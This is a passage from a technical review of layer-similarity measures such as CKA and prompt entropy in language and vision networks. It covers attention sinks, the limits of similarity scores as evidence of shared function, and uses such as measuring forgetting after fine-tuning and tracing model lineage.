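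Prompt entropy varied with depth differently in each architecture. It fell sharply in Pythia's middle layers and then recovered, stayed high throughout BERT, and changed only slightly in Mamba. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the dip was deeper in the larger ones. It also deepened during training, so passing text through many random layers doesn't fully explain it.

The type of input also changed the curve. When Skean and colleagues replaced some of the tokens in a text with others from the same text, entropy in Pythia's middle layers fell further. When they used random tokens from the whole vocabulary instead, entropy rose, mostly in the first few layers.

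To find out whether the dip is specific to language, Skean and colleagues examined five vision transformers. In four of them, image classification accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. The fifth, AIM, which learns to predict the next patch of an image, had an entropy dip in its middle layers and was most accurate there. The researchers conclude that autoregressive training causes the dip. The AIM result supports this explanation, but Mamba is also autoregressive and has only a mild dip, so the architecture must matter too.

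Low entropy also can't be necessary for good middle layers, because the middle layers of BERT and Mamba outperform the last layers without a pronounced dip in entropy. Skean and colleagues found strong correlations between several such measures and task performance across the layers of Pythia. But any two quantities that change smoothly with depth can correlate across a few dozen layers, so these correlations don't show that one causes the other.

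*Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) found a similar curve in two newer models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, entropy was high in the first layer, dropped sharply, and then rose to a peak around layer 27. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, it also started high, fell, and rose again, peaking at layer 28.

### One token can cause the dip

Skean and colleagues found that the dip was strong in the sums at the ends of a transformer's skip connections but mild inside the branches, which suggests that something large builds up in the sums. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces the dip to the first token of the text, usually a marker for the beginning. In the early layers of many models, this token's activation vector suddenly becomes 1,000 to 10,000 times as long.

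A short argument shows why this lowers prompt entropy. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, and let R be the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest eigenvalue of the token Gram matrix is the most squared activation that lies along any single direction. The direction of the first token captures all of M and some fraction α of R, so

λ₁ ≥ M + αR

The strongest direction's share is therefore at least (M + αR)/(M + R). When M is much larger than R, the share is close to 1, regardless of the other tokens.

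Suppose a text has 100 tokens. The first has a vector of length 100 and the others have vectors of length 1, so M = 10,000 and R = 99. The strongest direction has a share of at least 99 percent, and the entropy can't exceed 0.10 nats. Without the first token, the entropy could be as high as 4.6 nats. The other 99 vectors are the same in both cases, so the low entropy doesn't measure how much they differ from each other.

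Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found this pattern in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. From one layer to the next, changes in the length of the first token's vector had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy. Within each model, the vector's growth began at the same layer for every text, which was layer 5 in Pythia 410M. In the Pythia models they followed through training, it appeared after about 1,000 steps.

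They then removed the cause directly by blocking the first layer's feed-forward network in LLaMA3 8B from adding anything to the first token. The token's vector stayed within twice the length of the others, and entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. This is much stronger evidence than the correlation. Some models develop the large activation in several steps, and in those models the dip disappeared only when they blocked every step.

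The same intervention removed the attention sinks in this model. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of a head's attention even though it has little meaning. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to contribute still has to attend to something. The first token can fill this role because attending to it adds almost nothing to the other tokens. Before the intervention, at least 85 percent of the heads in the affected layers gave the first token an average of 30 percent or more of their attention, and afterward none did. In some other models, the sinks remained even when the entropy dip disappeared.

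Gemma 7B reaches the same imbalance differently. Its first token starts with a very long vector, and the model shrinks the other tokens' vectors. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar surge in Evo, a model of DNA sequences, beginning at layer 11.

### What very large activations do to CKA

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied entropy and attention, but their result also matters for CKA because, as an earlier section showed, a single dominant direction can determine a CKA score almost entirely. A first token with a very large norm can create such a direction, depending on how the researcher builds the representation.

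When each token is a row, large first tokens can make two layers look almost identical. For example, 1,000 texts of 100 tokens each give 100,000 rows. If the first tokens all have the same activations, with length 100, and the other tokens have length 1, the strongest pattern across the rows is whether a token comes first. After centering, this pattern has an eigenvalue of about 9.9 million. If the other tokens vary equally over 100 directions, each direction has an eigenvalue of only about 990. Two layers that share only the large first token would therefore have a CKA above 0.999. A similarity map would show the middle layers as one bright block, much like the blocks that a few unusual images produce in large ResNets.

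Each row is the average of a text's token vectors. If every text has the same number of tokens, the first token adds the same vector to each average, and centering removes it. If the lengths differ, the first token adds less to the average of a longer text. For example, a first token with norm 1,000 adds a vector of norm 50 to the average for a 20-token text, but only one of norm 10 for a 100-token text. The remaining tokens together add a vector of norm 1 at most. CKA then mainly compares the lengths of the texts, which are always the same for both layers.

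**Each row is the last token.** The first token's vector isn't part of the data, so it can't dominate the score directly.

Shuffling the texts wouldn't expose this problem, because it also breaks the match between text lengths. The shuffled score would be low, and the original score would look convincing. A better check is to recompute CKA without the first token. Scaling every token's vector to length 1 also works, because it reduces the first tokens in the 100,000-row example to about the same strength as any other direction.

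To limit extreme values before computing CKA, Wang and colleagues clip all features at the 95th percentile of absolute values and scale each text's vector to length 1. Excluding special markers is another common precaution, but it doesn't help if a model has no opening marker and the very large activation falls on the first word.

### Do different families of models agree?

Lu and colleagues describe the representations of large models as strongly similar across architectures and training objectives. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* states its main finding about language models in its title. Wu and Khosla showed in October 2026 that how closely models agree depends on the distances and texts used in the comparison.

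They compared 16 models. Eight, including BERT, read text in both directions, two are versions of GPT-2, and six are more recent models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They represented each sentence by the average of its token vectors, leaving out special tokens. Their main scores come from the second-to-last layer and use RSA with rank correlations, not CKA.

Over all pairs drawn from 10,000 web sentences, the average score between two models was about 0.53. When Wu and Khosla kept only pairs in which one sentence was among the other's 2,000 nearest neighbors in at least one of the two models, the score fell to about 0.31. With 50 neighbors, it was about 0.10. Models therefore agree fairly well on which sentences are broadly similar, but much less on how to rank the distances between close ones.

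The figure of 0.10 is a correlation, not the fraction of neighbors that models share. Some pairs are in the sample only because one model places them close together, and the other model may place them far apart, which lowers the correlation. The remaining distances also cover a narrower range, so small differences affect their order more. Wu and Khosla repeated the analysis with weights that favor pairs close together in both models and found the same pattern, so their selection of pairs probably isn't the only cause of the low correlation.

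This is consistent with the finding that agreement on neighbors grows with model capability, because that agreement can grow and still remain lower than agreement over all distances.

Broad differences in topic don't explain all of the agreement. Wu and Khosla generated groups of 50 sentences that shared a specific property and measured agreement within each group. The score was 0.50 for sentences with the same meaning and 0.52 for versions of the same task, compared with 0.48 across unrelated sentences. It fell to 0.33 for sentences that shared only their grammatical structure.

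They also changed the sentences given to one model and gave the other the originals. The table shows the average agreement before and after each change.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase with the same meaning | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Same words in random order | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Content words only, in random order | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Different logical scope | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Replacing "nobody is riding the bicycle" with "a person is riding the bicycle" is an example of a change in logical scope. To test such changes, Wu and Khosla compared the second model's distances between original and changed sentences with the first model's distances between the originals. The same test showed almost no effect when they swapped who did what to whom, rearranged clauses or reversed the order of two sentences.

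The models may still represent who did what despite this result. Swapping "president" and "doctor" in "the president advised the doctor" keeps the same words, and averaging over tokens removes much of the information about their order. Changing the scope, by contrast, replaces a word. Wu and Khosla note that their changes can affect several properties at once, so the larger drop can't be attributed to logic alone.

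Some of the agreement doesn't depend on meaning. The score was 0.31 when both models received lists of invented words, compared with 0.38 for lists of real words and 0.34 for grammatical sentences with invented content words. Spelling and length may explain part of this agreement. A comparison with untrained models could test that.

### Which stages of processing does the evidence support?

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that autoregressive transformers process text in three stages. Roughly the first 20 percent of the layers mix information between tokens. The next layers, up to about 85 percent of the depth, compress this information and do little mixing, and the last layers refine it into a prediction of the next token.

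Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found direct evidence for the change in mixing by measuring how widely each token spreads its attention over earlier tokens. This measure was above 0.7 in the early layers and dropped sharply when the first token's representation became very large. The drop comes at different depths in different models. In some, the mixing stage covers only the first layer, so the 20 percent mark isn't a general boundary.

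The evidence for compression is weaker. The intervention on the first token shows what causes the low entropy, but most of it reflects the size of one token's vector. It doesn't show that the model discards information about the other words. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that compression makes the middle layers useful for tasks such as classification, but they measured the intervention's effects on entropy, attention and vector lengths, which doesn't test this. In Evo, the recommended layer for extracting features is layer 10, just before compression sets in, which suggests that a useful layer doesn't need low entropy.

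There is better evidence that middle and late layers suit different tasks. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested each layer on the same multiple-choice questions in two ways. Linear probes were most accurate at 25 to 75 percent of the model's depth and then got worse. When they applied the model's own output step to each layer instead, accuracy stayed flat until about halfway and then rose toward the end. The second test favors late layers, because an earlier layer may contain the answer in a form that the output step can't use. The probes don't have this problem, and their decline in accuracy agrees with the results of Skean and colleagues.

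Wu and Khosla repeated their tests at matching relative depths, such as halfway through each model. In the first layer, two models' representations matched nearly as well when one model received scrambled sentences as when both received the originals, and better than when one received paraphrases. In deeper layers, paraphrases produced almost as close a match as the originals, while the gap between scrambled sentences and the originals widened. The effect of logical scope was smallest in the first layer, grew through the middle layers and shrank again toward the output.

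These results support a gradual shift from which words a text contains toward how they combine. The shift appeared on average across 16 models and under two other similarity measures, so it is less likely to be specific to one model family or method. However, Wu and Khosla matched layers by relative depth in advance. Their curves therefore show that similar changes occur as depth increases, but not that the middle layer of one model most closely matches the middle layer of another. The curves also show no sharp boundaries between stages. The clearest boundary in language models is the layer where the first token's representation suddenly grows, and its position varies between models.

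## Does a high similarity score mean that two layers do the same thing?

A high CKA score does not guarantee that two layers do the same job, though researchers often conclude that they do. That conclusion requires two inferences. The first is from a high score to shared geometry, meaning that both layers arrange the inputs in the same way, apart from a rotation and a change of overall scale. The second is from shared geometry to shared function, meaning that both layers give later layers the same information, which those layers use to produce the same outputs. Either inference can fail even with unlimited data, which removes the sampling bias described earlier.

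### How close are the activations?

If linear CKA is exactly 1, a rotation and a rescaling turn one layer's activations into the other's. *Contravariance Theory* proves a weaker version for scores just below 1. Suppose we rotate and rescale one layer to fit another that is at least as wide. Expressed as a share of the wider layer's variance, the squared error that remains is at most

√(2r(1 − c) / γ)

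where c is the CKA score, γ is the wider layer's participation ratio, and r is at most the number of neurons in both layers together.

With 500 neurons in each layer and γ = 50, a score of 0.999 guarantees that at most 20 percent of the variance is unmatched. At 0.99 the limit is 63 percent, and below 0.975 it exceeds 100 percent, so the score guarantees nothing. These limits describe the worst case, but such cases are easy to construct. In an earlier example, two layers shared one strong pattern and differed on a hundred weak ones. They scored 0.99, although half of their variance was unmatched.

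### Moving some inputs away from the rest

A low score can be just as misleading. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens when some inputs stay in place and all the others move the same distance in the same direction. As that distance grows, the linear CKA between the original and the changed activations approaches

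(ρ / (1 − ρ)) · (‖m‖² / v) · √γ

Here ρ is the share of inputs that stay in place, m is their mean activation vector, v is the average squared length of all activation vectors, and γ is the participation ratio. The last three are computed from the original activations after centering.

In the four-input example, layer 2 is layer 0 with inputs c and d moved four units away from a and b along a new third neuron. This lowers the score to 0.33, and the score would fall to 0 if c and d moved far enough, because the mean of a and b in layer 0 is zero. If the next layer gives the third neuron a weight of zero, its output is the same whether its input is layer 0 or layer 2.

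A single input can cause this. With 10,000 inputs and γ = 50, moving a typical input very far away lowers the score to about 0.0007. To lower the score to 0.1, that input's activation vector would have to be roughly 120 times as long as the others. Such a large ratio is unusual for an image, but the first token in many language models far exceeds it.

Davari and colleagues tested a less extreme case on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They took the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 training images and found the linear boundaries that best separated the classes. These boundaries classified about 91 percent of the images correctly. They then shifted the activations for all the images of one class in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries. CKA between the original and shifted activations fell to almost 0, but a single linear classifier could still label more than 90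 percent of the images correctly from either set.

A Gaussian kernel doesn't solve the problem. On artificial data, CKA dropped below 0.2 with a linear kernel and with Gaussian kernels whose bandwidth was the median distance or half of it. A bandwidth of 0.2 times the median left the score unchanged, because such a kernel depends mainly on distances between close neighbors, which moved together. But that bandwidth did worst among the Gaussian kernels in the earlier layer-matching test.

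### Rewriting a similarity map

Davari and colleagues also changed whole similarity maps by retraining a CIFAR-10 network to produce a map of their choice while keeping the original network's outputs. Whenever accuracy on a separate set of images fell too far, they put less weight on matching the map. The table shows the test accuracy for three target maps.

| Target map | Linear CKA | Gaussian CKA |
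|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| First and last layers alike | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| All layers alike | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| All layers different | 85.4% | 84.3% |

They even produced maps that resembled a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword, with accuracies between 85.3 and 85.7 percent.

The network whose layers all looked alike shows how this is possible. In its last hidden layer, some images of a single class had moved far away from all the others. Davari and colleagues hadn't specified how the network should raise its similarity scores, and training produced the same kind of extreme activations that create blocks in large ResNets.

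The blocks were also easy to remove, as with the training penalty described earlier. Davari and colleagues took ResNet-34 networks with two, four and five times the standard width and retrained them to reproduce the map of a standard-width network. Accuracy changed from 93.9 to 93.3 percent at twice the standard width, from 93.7 to 94.1 percent at four times, and from 93.7 to 93.2 percent at five times.

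These experiments show that a network's accuracy puts almost no constraint on its CKA map, but not that ordinary training produces arbitrary maps, since ordinary training doesn't optimize CKA scores. Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to cast doubt on earlier work that used CKA, and they advise the most caution when nobody knows how a network was trained, as with many models downloaded from the internet. Still, researchers need to check maps from large ResNets and language models by recomputing them without the extreme inputs, even if nobody has tampered with the networks.

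### Losing information without losing similarity

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether similarity measures respond when a layer loses information that matters for a task. They deleted the principal components of the last layer of the language model BERT one after another, starting with the weakest. At each point they trained a linear probe to tell positive from negative movie reviews.

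They counted the loss as detected once a measure showed a larger difference between the damaged layer and the original than it usually shows between two BERT models trained from different random weights. Besides CKA and projection-weighted CCA, they tested the Procrustes distance, which rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
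|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe was 80 percent accurate on the full layer, compared with 50 percent for guessing. By the time CKA detected the loss, more than half of that 30-point advantage was gone.

The four-input example has the same problem on a smaller scale. Deleting the weakest component of layer 1 removes the label and leaves layer 0, yet layers 0 and 1 have a CKA of 0.985. The Procrustes distance is more sensitive to the difference because it depends on the square roots of the eigenvalues that CKA uses. Rescaled to match CKA, so that 1 means identical, it is 0.943.

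Deleting the weakest components is a particularly hard test for CKA, and networks don't usually lose information this way. Ding and colleagues therefore ran broader tests on groups of BERT models. In each group, they took the most accurate case as a reference and checked whether cases less similar to it also differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations.

| What varied | Accuracy on | CKA | Procrustes | Projection-weighted CCA |
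|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and starting weights | Movie reviews (probe) | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components and starting weights | Movie reviews (probe) | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning run | Sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

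CKA did best when comparing different layers, where both geometry and accuracy change a lot. It did much worse at predicting how networks with the same design would handle unusual inputs. The fine-tuned models in the third row all did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. For image networks tested on corrupted photographs, the correlation was only 0.04 for CKA and 0.06 for Procrustes.

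### Easy features can hide hard ones

Networks also represent some features much more strongly than others that they use just as much. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to output two features of its input, an easy one that was a linear function of the input and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. The network output both perfectly on new inputs, but in its last hidden layer the easy feature accounted for more than 50 percent of the variance and the hard one for only about 5 percent.

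CKA squares these differences in variance. Suppose that the easy feature occupies one direction with 50 percent of the variance, the hard feature occupies another with 5 percent, and the rest is spread evenly over 45 other directions. A second network with the same proportions could share only the easy feature and still have a CKA of 0.97 with the first. Sharing the hard feature as well would raise the score to just 0.98.

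Lampinen and colleagues found the same effect with RSA. A network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard features looked less like each other than like networks trained on easy features of the same inputs. The networks with the most similar representations weren't the ones that computed the most similar functions.

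There are two proposed reasons why easy features take up more of a representation's variance than hard ones. One is that networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned early take up more of the variance. When the network learned the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. The other is that a nonlinear feature can be computed in several ways that lead to different geometries.

The label in the four-input example is such a feature. One network could have a neuron that is active only on a and another that is active only on b. A second network could have one neuron for c and one for d. Rectifying neurons can produce either layer, and a linear model can predict the label perfectly from either one. The linear CKA between the two layers is only 0.20, because the first layer responds identically to c and d, while the second responds identically to a and b.

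Researchers often take the similarity between two networks with the same training, or between two animals, as the highest score a model could reach. But if the two networks or animals compute a hard feature in different ways, their similarity score doesn't reflect that feature, and a model that lacks it can still reach the supposed maximum.

### One function, many geometries

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the full range of possible geometries for a network simple enough to analyze exactly. It has one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, so its output is W₂W₁x. The hidden layer must be at least as wide as the narrower of the input and the output. The next layer can undo any invertible linear map of the hidden activations, so the output stays the same.

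Braun and colleagues derived formulas for all the weights that solve a given task as well as possible, and found that these weights allow almost any hidden geometry. In one demonstration, where the task was to place items in a hierarchy, they chose weights that arranged the items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved the task. Two networks can also have the same hidden layer but compute different functions, because their output weights W₂ can differ.

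The best solutions can have a range of Gram matrices, but those with the smallest sum of squared weights all share one. That matrix depends only on the training data, so the geometry of these solutions reflects the task.

Braun and colleagues show that resistance to noise in the weights pushes a network toward such solutions, while resistance to noise in the inputs doesn't. A chain of two weights with w₁w₂ = 1 shows why. Input noise is multiplied by w₁w₂, so it has the same effect on the output whatever the individual weights are. But if each weight has an independent random error of variance σ², the expected squared error in the output for an input of 1 is about σ²(w₁² + w₂²). This is 2σ² when both weights are 1, but about 16σ² when they are 4 and ¼.

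This is the best argument that similarity scores are evidence about function. Training usually involves noisy updates and often penalizes large weights, so trained networks may occupy only a small part of the possible range. Braun and colleagues report that nonlinear networks follow the same principles in simulations. However, their proofs cover only linear networks with one hidden layer, and nobody has measured how close large networks come to the minimum. Even if two trained networks have the same geometry, that geometry may reflect what makes a solution robust more than what the solution computes.

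*Contravariance Theory* shows that even a very close relationship between two nonlinear networks doesn't guarantee a high score. It calls two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns one exactly into the other without merging any directions. Take two features that are uncorrelated across the inputs and vary equally. Network A has M neurons that compute the first feature and one that computes the second, while network B has one for the first and M for the second. In both networks the next layer divides its weight evenly among the copies, so the outputs are identical. The two layers are weakly aligned, but their linear CKA is

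2M / (M² + 1)

The score is 0.80 for M = 2, 0.20 for M = 10 and 0.02 for M = 100.

The construction assumes at least four inputs and places no limit on how many copies a network may have. It rules out a general guarantee, but it isn't evidence that trained networks look like this. The paper's main theorems, which show that networks solving hard tasks must resemble each other neuron by neuron, apply only to networks without redundant neurons. This condition excludes copies but still allows differences in scale, because a network with rectifying neurons can strengthen a feature in one layer and weaken it in the next.

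### Which measure best tracks known differences?

CKA can fail in many ways, so another measure might do better. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) compares 24 measures on images, text and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). It uses six tests, 14 network architectures and seven data sets. The table describes the tests and gives linear CKA's results for images, text and graphs, with one network and one data set for each.

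| Test | Graphs | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do less similar networks differ more in accuracy? | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.36 |
| Do less similar networks differ more in their predictions? | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Can it separate networks trained with different shares of random labels? | 0.66 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Can it separate networks that learned to rely on a planted clue to different degrees? | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
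| Can it separate networks trained with different amounts of altered data? | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Does similarity fall as layers get farther apart? | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The results for accuracy, predictions and distance between layers are rank correlations. The others measure how well CKA separates the groups of networks, where 1 means perfect separation.

Across all tests, CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which measures how many of an input's nearest neighbors are the same in both layers, ranked first for images. Measures based on neighbors also did best on graphs. No measure was best on every test, and most ranked high on some and low on others. Even for text, CKA barely distinguished BERT models that had learned to use a planted clue from those that had not. The best measures on that test scored 0.64.

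Klabunde and colleagues used only the last hidden layer in their tests, except when comparing layers at different distances. The networks in the accuracy and prediction tests differed only in their random seeds, so the differences to detect were fairly small. The researchers also acknowledge that two networks can behave identically and still work differently inside, so a measure that distinguishes them isn't necessarily wrong.

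### What an average over random tasks leaves out

Despite these problems, similarity scores are still related to decoding, a link that Harvey and colleagues studied. CKA reflects how well the predictions of two heavily penalized linear models, one fitted to each layer, agree on average over random tasks.

The average doesn't show how much the layers differ on any particular task. For a random target in the four-input example, the predictions from layers 0 and 1 have an average squared length of about 32, and the average squared distance between the two layers' predictions is 1. All of that distance comes from the label, which is the only task that matters in the example.

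Random tasks also differ from the tasks people care about. A random target gives every input an unrelated value, so on 10,000 inputs any one meaningful labeling accounts for only about a ten-thousandth of the target's variance. The next layer can also use large weights to pick up a weak feature and can combine features nonlinearly, unlike a heavily penalized linear model.

A high CKA score still guarantees that any sufficiently strong pattern in one layer is at least partly present in the other. If we scale both centered Gram matrices to length 1, a CKA of c places them √(2(1 − c)) apart, and their effects on any single pattern can't differ by more than that. A pattern's relative strength is its eigenvalue divided by the square root of the sum of all squared eigenvalues. The guarantee covers every pattern whose relative strength exceeds √(2(1 − c)).

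| CKA | Relative strength above which a pattern can't be missing |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 0.999 | 0.04 |

In a layer that uses 50 directions equally, each has a relative strength of 0.14. Another layer could lack one of these directions and the two layers would still have a similarity score of 0.99. In the four-input example, the label's relative strength in layer 1 is 0.174. This is below the limit of 0.175 for layers 0 and 1, so layer 0 can lack the label.

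### Testing function directly

Three kinds of experiment test function more directly than a similarity score does.

Probes can check a layer only for information that the researcher thought to look for. Ding and colleagues note that a small set of probes may miss differences between layers, and that networks whose layers have similar probe accuracy often differ widely in their accuracy on unusual inputs. A failed probe also doesn't prove that the information is absent. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate correctly with encrypted numbers even though their patterns have no obvious relation to the calculation.

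Removing a layer tests whether the network depends on it. Researchers used this test to check whether the blocks in large ResNets contained unnecessary layers. It can overstate a layer's importance, because the later layers receive activations unlike those they received in training. A more targeted test changes only one feature of the layer. Lampinen and colleagues count a pattern of activity as a representation of something only if a decoder can read it reliably and changing it alters the system's behavior in the expected way.

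**Network stitching** joins the front of one network to the back of another. The front processes the input up to a chosen layer, a small connector translates the activations, and the back computes the output. Training changes only the connector's weights. If the combined network is as accurate as the one that supplied the back, the front's last layer contains the information the back needs.

The table shows this for pairs of layers from the four-input example, using a linear connector that can also add constants. In each case, the back computes the label using only the neurons that encode the label in its own network.

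| Front ends with | Back normally follows | Linear CKA | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | Layer 1 | 0.985 | at most 3 of 4 |
| Layer 1 | Layer 2 | 0.492 | 4 of 4 |
| Neurons for a and b | Neurons for c and d | 0.20 | 4 of 4 |

A researcher interested in the label would want the CKA scores in the reverse order. The pair with the highest score is the only one that can't be stitched together.

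The connector has to be simple, because a nonlinear one could compute the label from layer 0 by itself, and we would wrongly attribute its success to the front. Repeating the experiment with an untrained front shows how well the connector and the back perform without a trained one. Success shows that the back can use the front's information, but the front's own network may use it differently.

### What can a score support?

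A high score supports the claim that two layers share their strongest patterns on the inputs tested. It doesn't cover patterns weaker than the threshold above. To claim that the layers do the same job, a researcher needs evidence about that job, such as a stitching experiment in both directions or a comparison of the effects of changing the same feature in each network.

We can conclude less from a low score than from a high one. A low score can mean that the layers contain different information, but it can also come from a difference in scale, copied neurons, a few extreme inputs or another way of computing the same feature. If CKA stays low when it is recomputed without the extreme inputs, they are not the cause. If a linear map predicts each layer well from the other on new inputs, the layers probably differ in how strongly they represent features, not in which features they represent.

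A change in score is easiest to interpret when the inputs, the kernel and the network's design stay the same. CKA has done best in tests under these conditions, where it reliably falls as two layers of a network get farther apart. A drop from 0.9 to 0.5 during training means that the strong patterns have changed or that a few inputs have moved a long way, and finding out which requires looking at the activations. A score that stays at 0.99 doesn't rule out an important change, because a network could learn or lose a weak feature that determines its answers on rare inputs and the score would hardly move.

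## What are kernel comparisons of layers used for?

Changes in a similarity score are easiest to interpret when the network's design stays fixed, as when researchers compare a model with a later version of itself.

### What does fine-tuning change?

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a new task. It often causes forgetting, where the model gets worse at things it could do before. A developer who sees benchmark scores fall after fine-tuning needs to know whether the model has lost an ability or has only learned an answer format that the benchmarks don't accept.

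Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used a kernel comparison to check this in *RL's Razor*. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, a language model with 3 billion parameters, in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers from an outside source. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Both methods could reach high accuracy on the new tasks, but supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on older benchmarks much more.

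They then ran random Wikipedia paragraphs, unrelated to the new tasks, through the original and fine-tuned models. They used CKNNA, a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbors in both models, to compare the Gram matrices. Similarity to the original was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, for models with similar accuracy on the new task. The models' representations of unrelated text had also changed by different amounts, so the difference in forgetting was not just a matter of format.

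Computing a similarity score for each layer shows where a model's representations changed, which a single score for the whole model can't. But each layer's representation also depends on the layers before it, so a low score at layer 20 may come from new weights at layer 5. Restoring the original weights one layer at a time would separate the effect of a layer's own new weights from changes carried over from earlier layers.

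Shenfeld and colleagues found that a simpler measurement, the KL divergence, predicted forgetting well. It measures how far the fine-tuned model's output probabilities have moved from the original's, and it requires inputs only from the new task. They tested it on a small network trained to tell odd digits from even ones and to classify pictures of clothing. They then fine-tuned the network on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measurement explained.

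| What changed between the original and the fine-tuned network | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Output probabilities (KL divergence) | 0.96 |
| Weights (spectral norm) | 0.58 |
| Activations (L2 distance) | 0.55 |

In the language models, the KL divergence explained less, with an R² of 0.71. The activation measure in the table is a direct distance between activations, so the table doesn't show how well CKNNA would have predicted forgetting. A direct distance makes sense here because a fine-tuned network keeps its original neurons.

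In another experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues chose the supervised labels to minimize the KL divergence, and supervised fine-tuning then caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. A developer who wants to limit forgetting should therefore track the outputs during training, and can use a kernel comparison afterward to check whether a fall in benchmark scores reflects a change in the model's internal representations.

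### Which model was this one built from?

Some developers fine-tune someone else's language model and claim to have trained their own from scratch, which may break the original model's license. In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed using linear CKA to detect this. They ran 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions with true and false answers, through both models and compared the activations at layer 18. With Llama-2-7B as the original, models derived from it scored 0.997 on average and unrelated models 0.22.

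One study compared CKA with three other methods. The simplest takes the cosine similarity between two models' weights. Another compares combinations of weights that don't change when the neurons are reordered, and the last compares the models' output spaces.

| Model derived from Llama-2-7B | Weights | Weight combinations | Outputs | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on 5 million tokens | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
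| Fine-tuned on 1.8 billion tokens | 0.025 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned on 13 billion tokens | 0.013 | 0.500 | 0.703 | 0.997 |
| Fine-tuned on 700 billion tokens | 0.010 | 0.226 | 0.637 | 0.996 |
| Cut down to 1.3 billion parameters | 0 | 0.351 | 1.000 | 0.968 |

Comparing weights is enough to detect that a suspect model was derived from another if it was only lightly fine-tuned. CKA works clearly better after heavy fine-tuning, and it also works when the suspect model has fewer neurons per layer than the original. Zhang and colleagues report a CKA score of exactly 1 after reordering the neurons, but this follows from the definition of CKA and didn't need an experiment.

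Zhang and colleagues' results for merged models are weaker than they look. FuseLLM-7B combines the output distributions of Llama-2, OpenLLaMA and MPT. Its CKA with them was 0.9996, 0.67 and 0.62, and Zhang and colleagues count all three as successful identifications. But CKA is the cosine of an angle, and a score of 0.9996 puts FuseLLM within 2 degrees of Llama-2. On the same inputs and layers, Llama-2 itself must therefore score 0.65 to 0.69 with OpenLLaMA and 0.60 to 0.64 with MPT. Llama-2 wasn't built from either of them, so FuseLLM's scores with them aren't evidence of a merger. A threshold for accusing a developer would have to be well above 0.7.

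The number of inputs also affects the score. Unrelated models' scores fell as Zhang and colleagues added samples, eventually dropping below 0.2. Ordinary CKA's sampling bias would produce the same decline. Two unrelated layers that each use 40 directions would score 0.20 by chance on 200 inputs. This bias makes no practical difference when the score being compared against is 0.997, but it could affect borderline cases.

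Llemma, which specializes in mathematics, still had a CKA of 0.996 with Llama-2 after 700 billion extra tokens of training and a large change in what it was trained to do. Shenfeld and colleagues measured a CKNNA of only 0.56 after much less training, by supervised fine-tuning. The two results come from different models and inputs, but the measures also differ. CKA depends on the strongest patterns across all the inputs, and CKNNA only on near neighbors. CKA's stability makes it useful for tracing a model's ancestry but a poor test of whether fine-tuning changed the model's abilities.

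*Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reran the method on 34 public models as a baseline for a newer technique. It ranked the candidates for each of 22 suspect models by CKA, and the correct one came first in 15 cases and among the top three in 21. The probability that a related pair scored higher than an unrelated one was 0.95 to 0.97 in two versions of the test. CKA may be better at identifying a model's family than its direct parent. If two models each have a CKA of 0.995 with the same original, their CKA with each other must be at least 0.98, which makes siblings hard to tell from parents. The rerun used the same layer number in every model, although the relative depth of that layer can vary between models.

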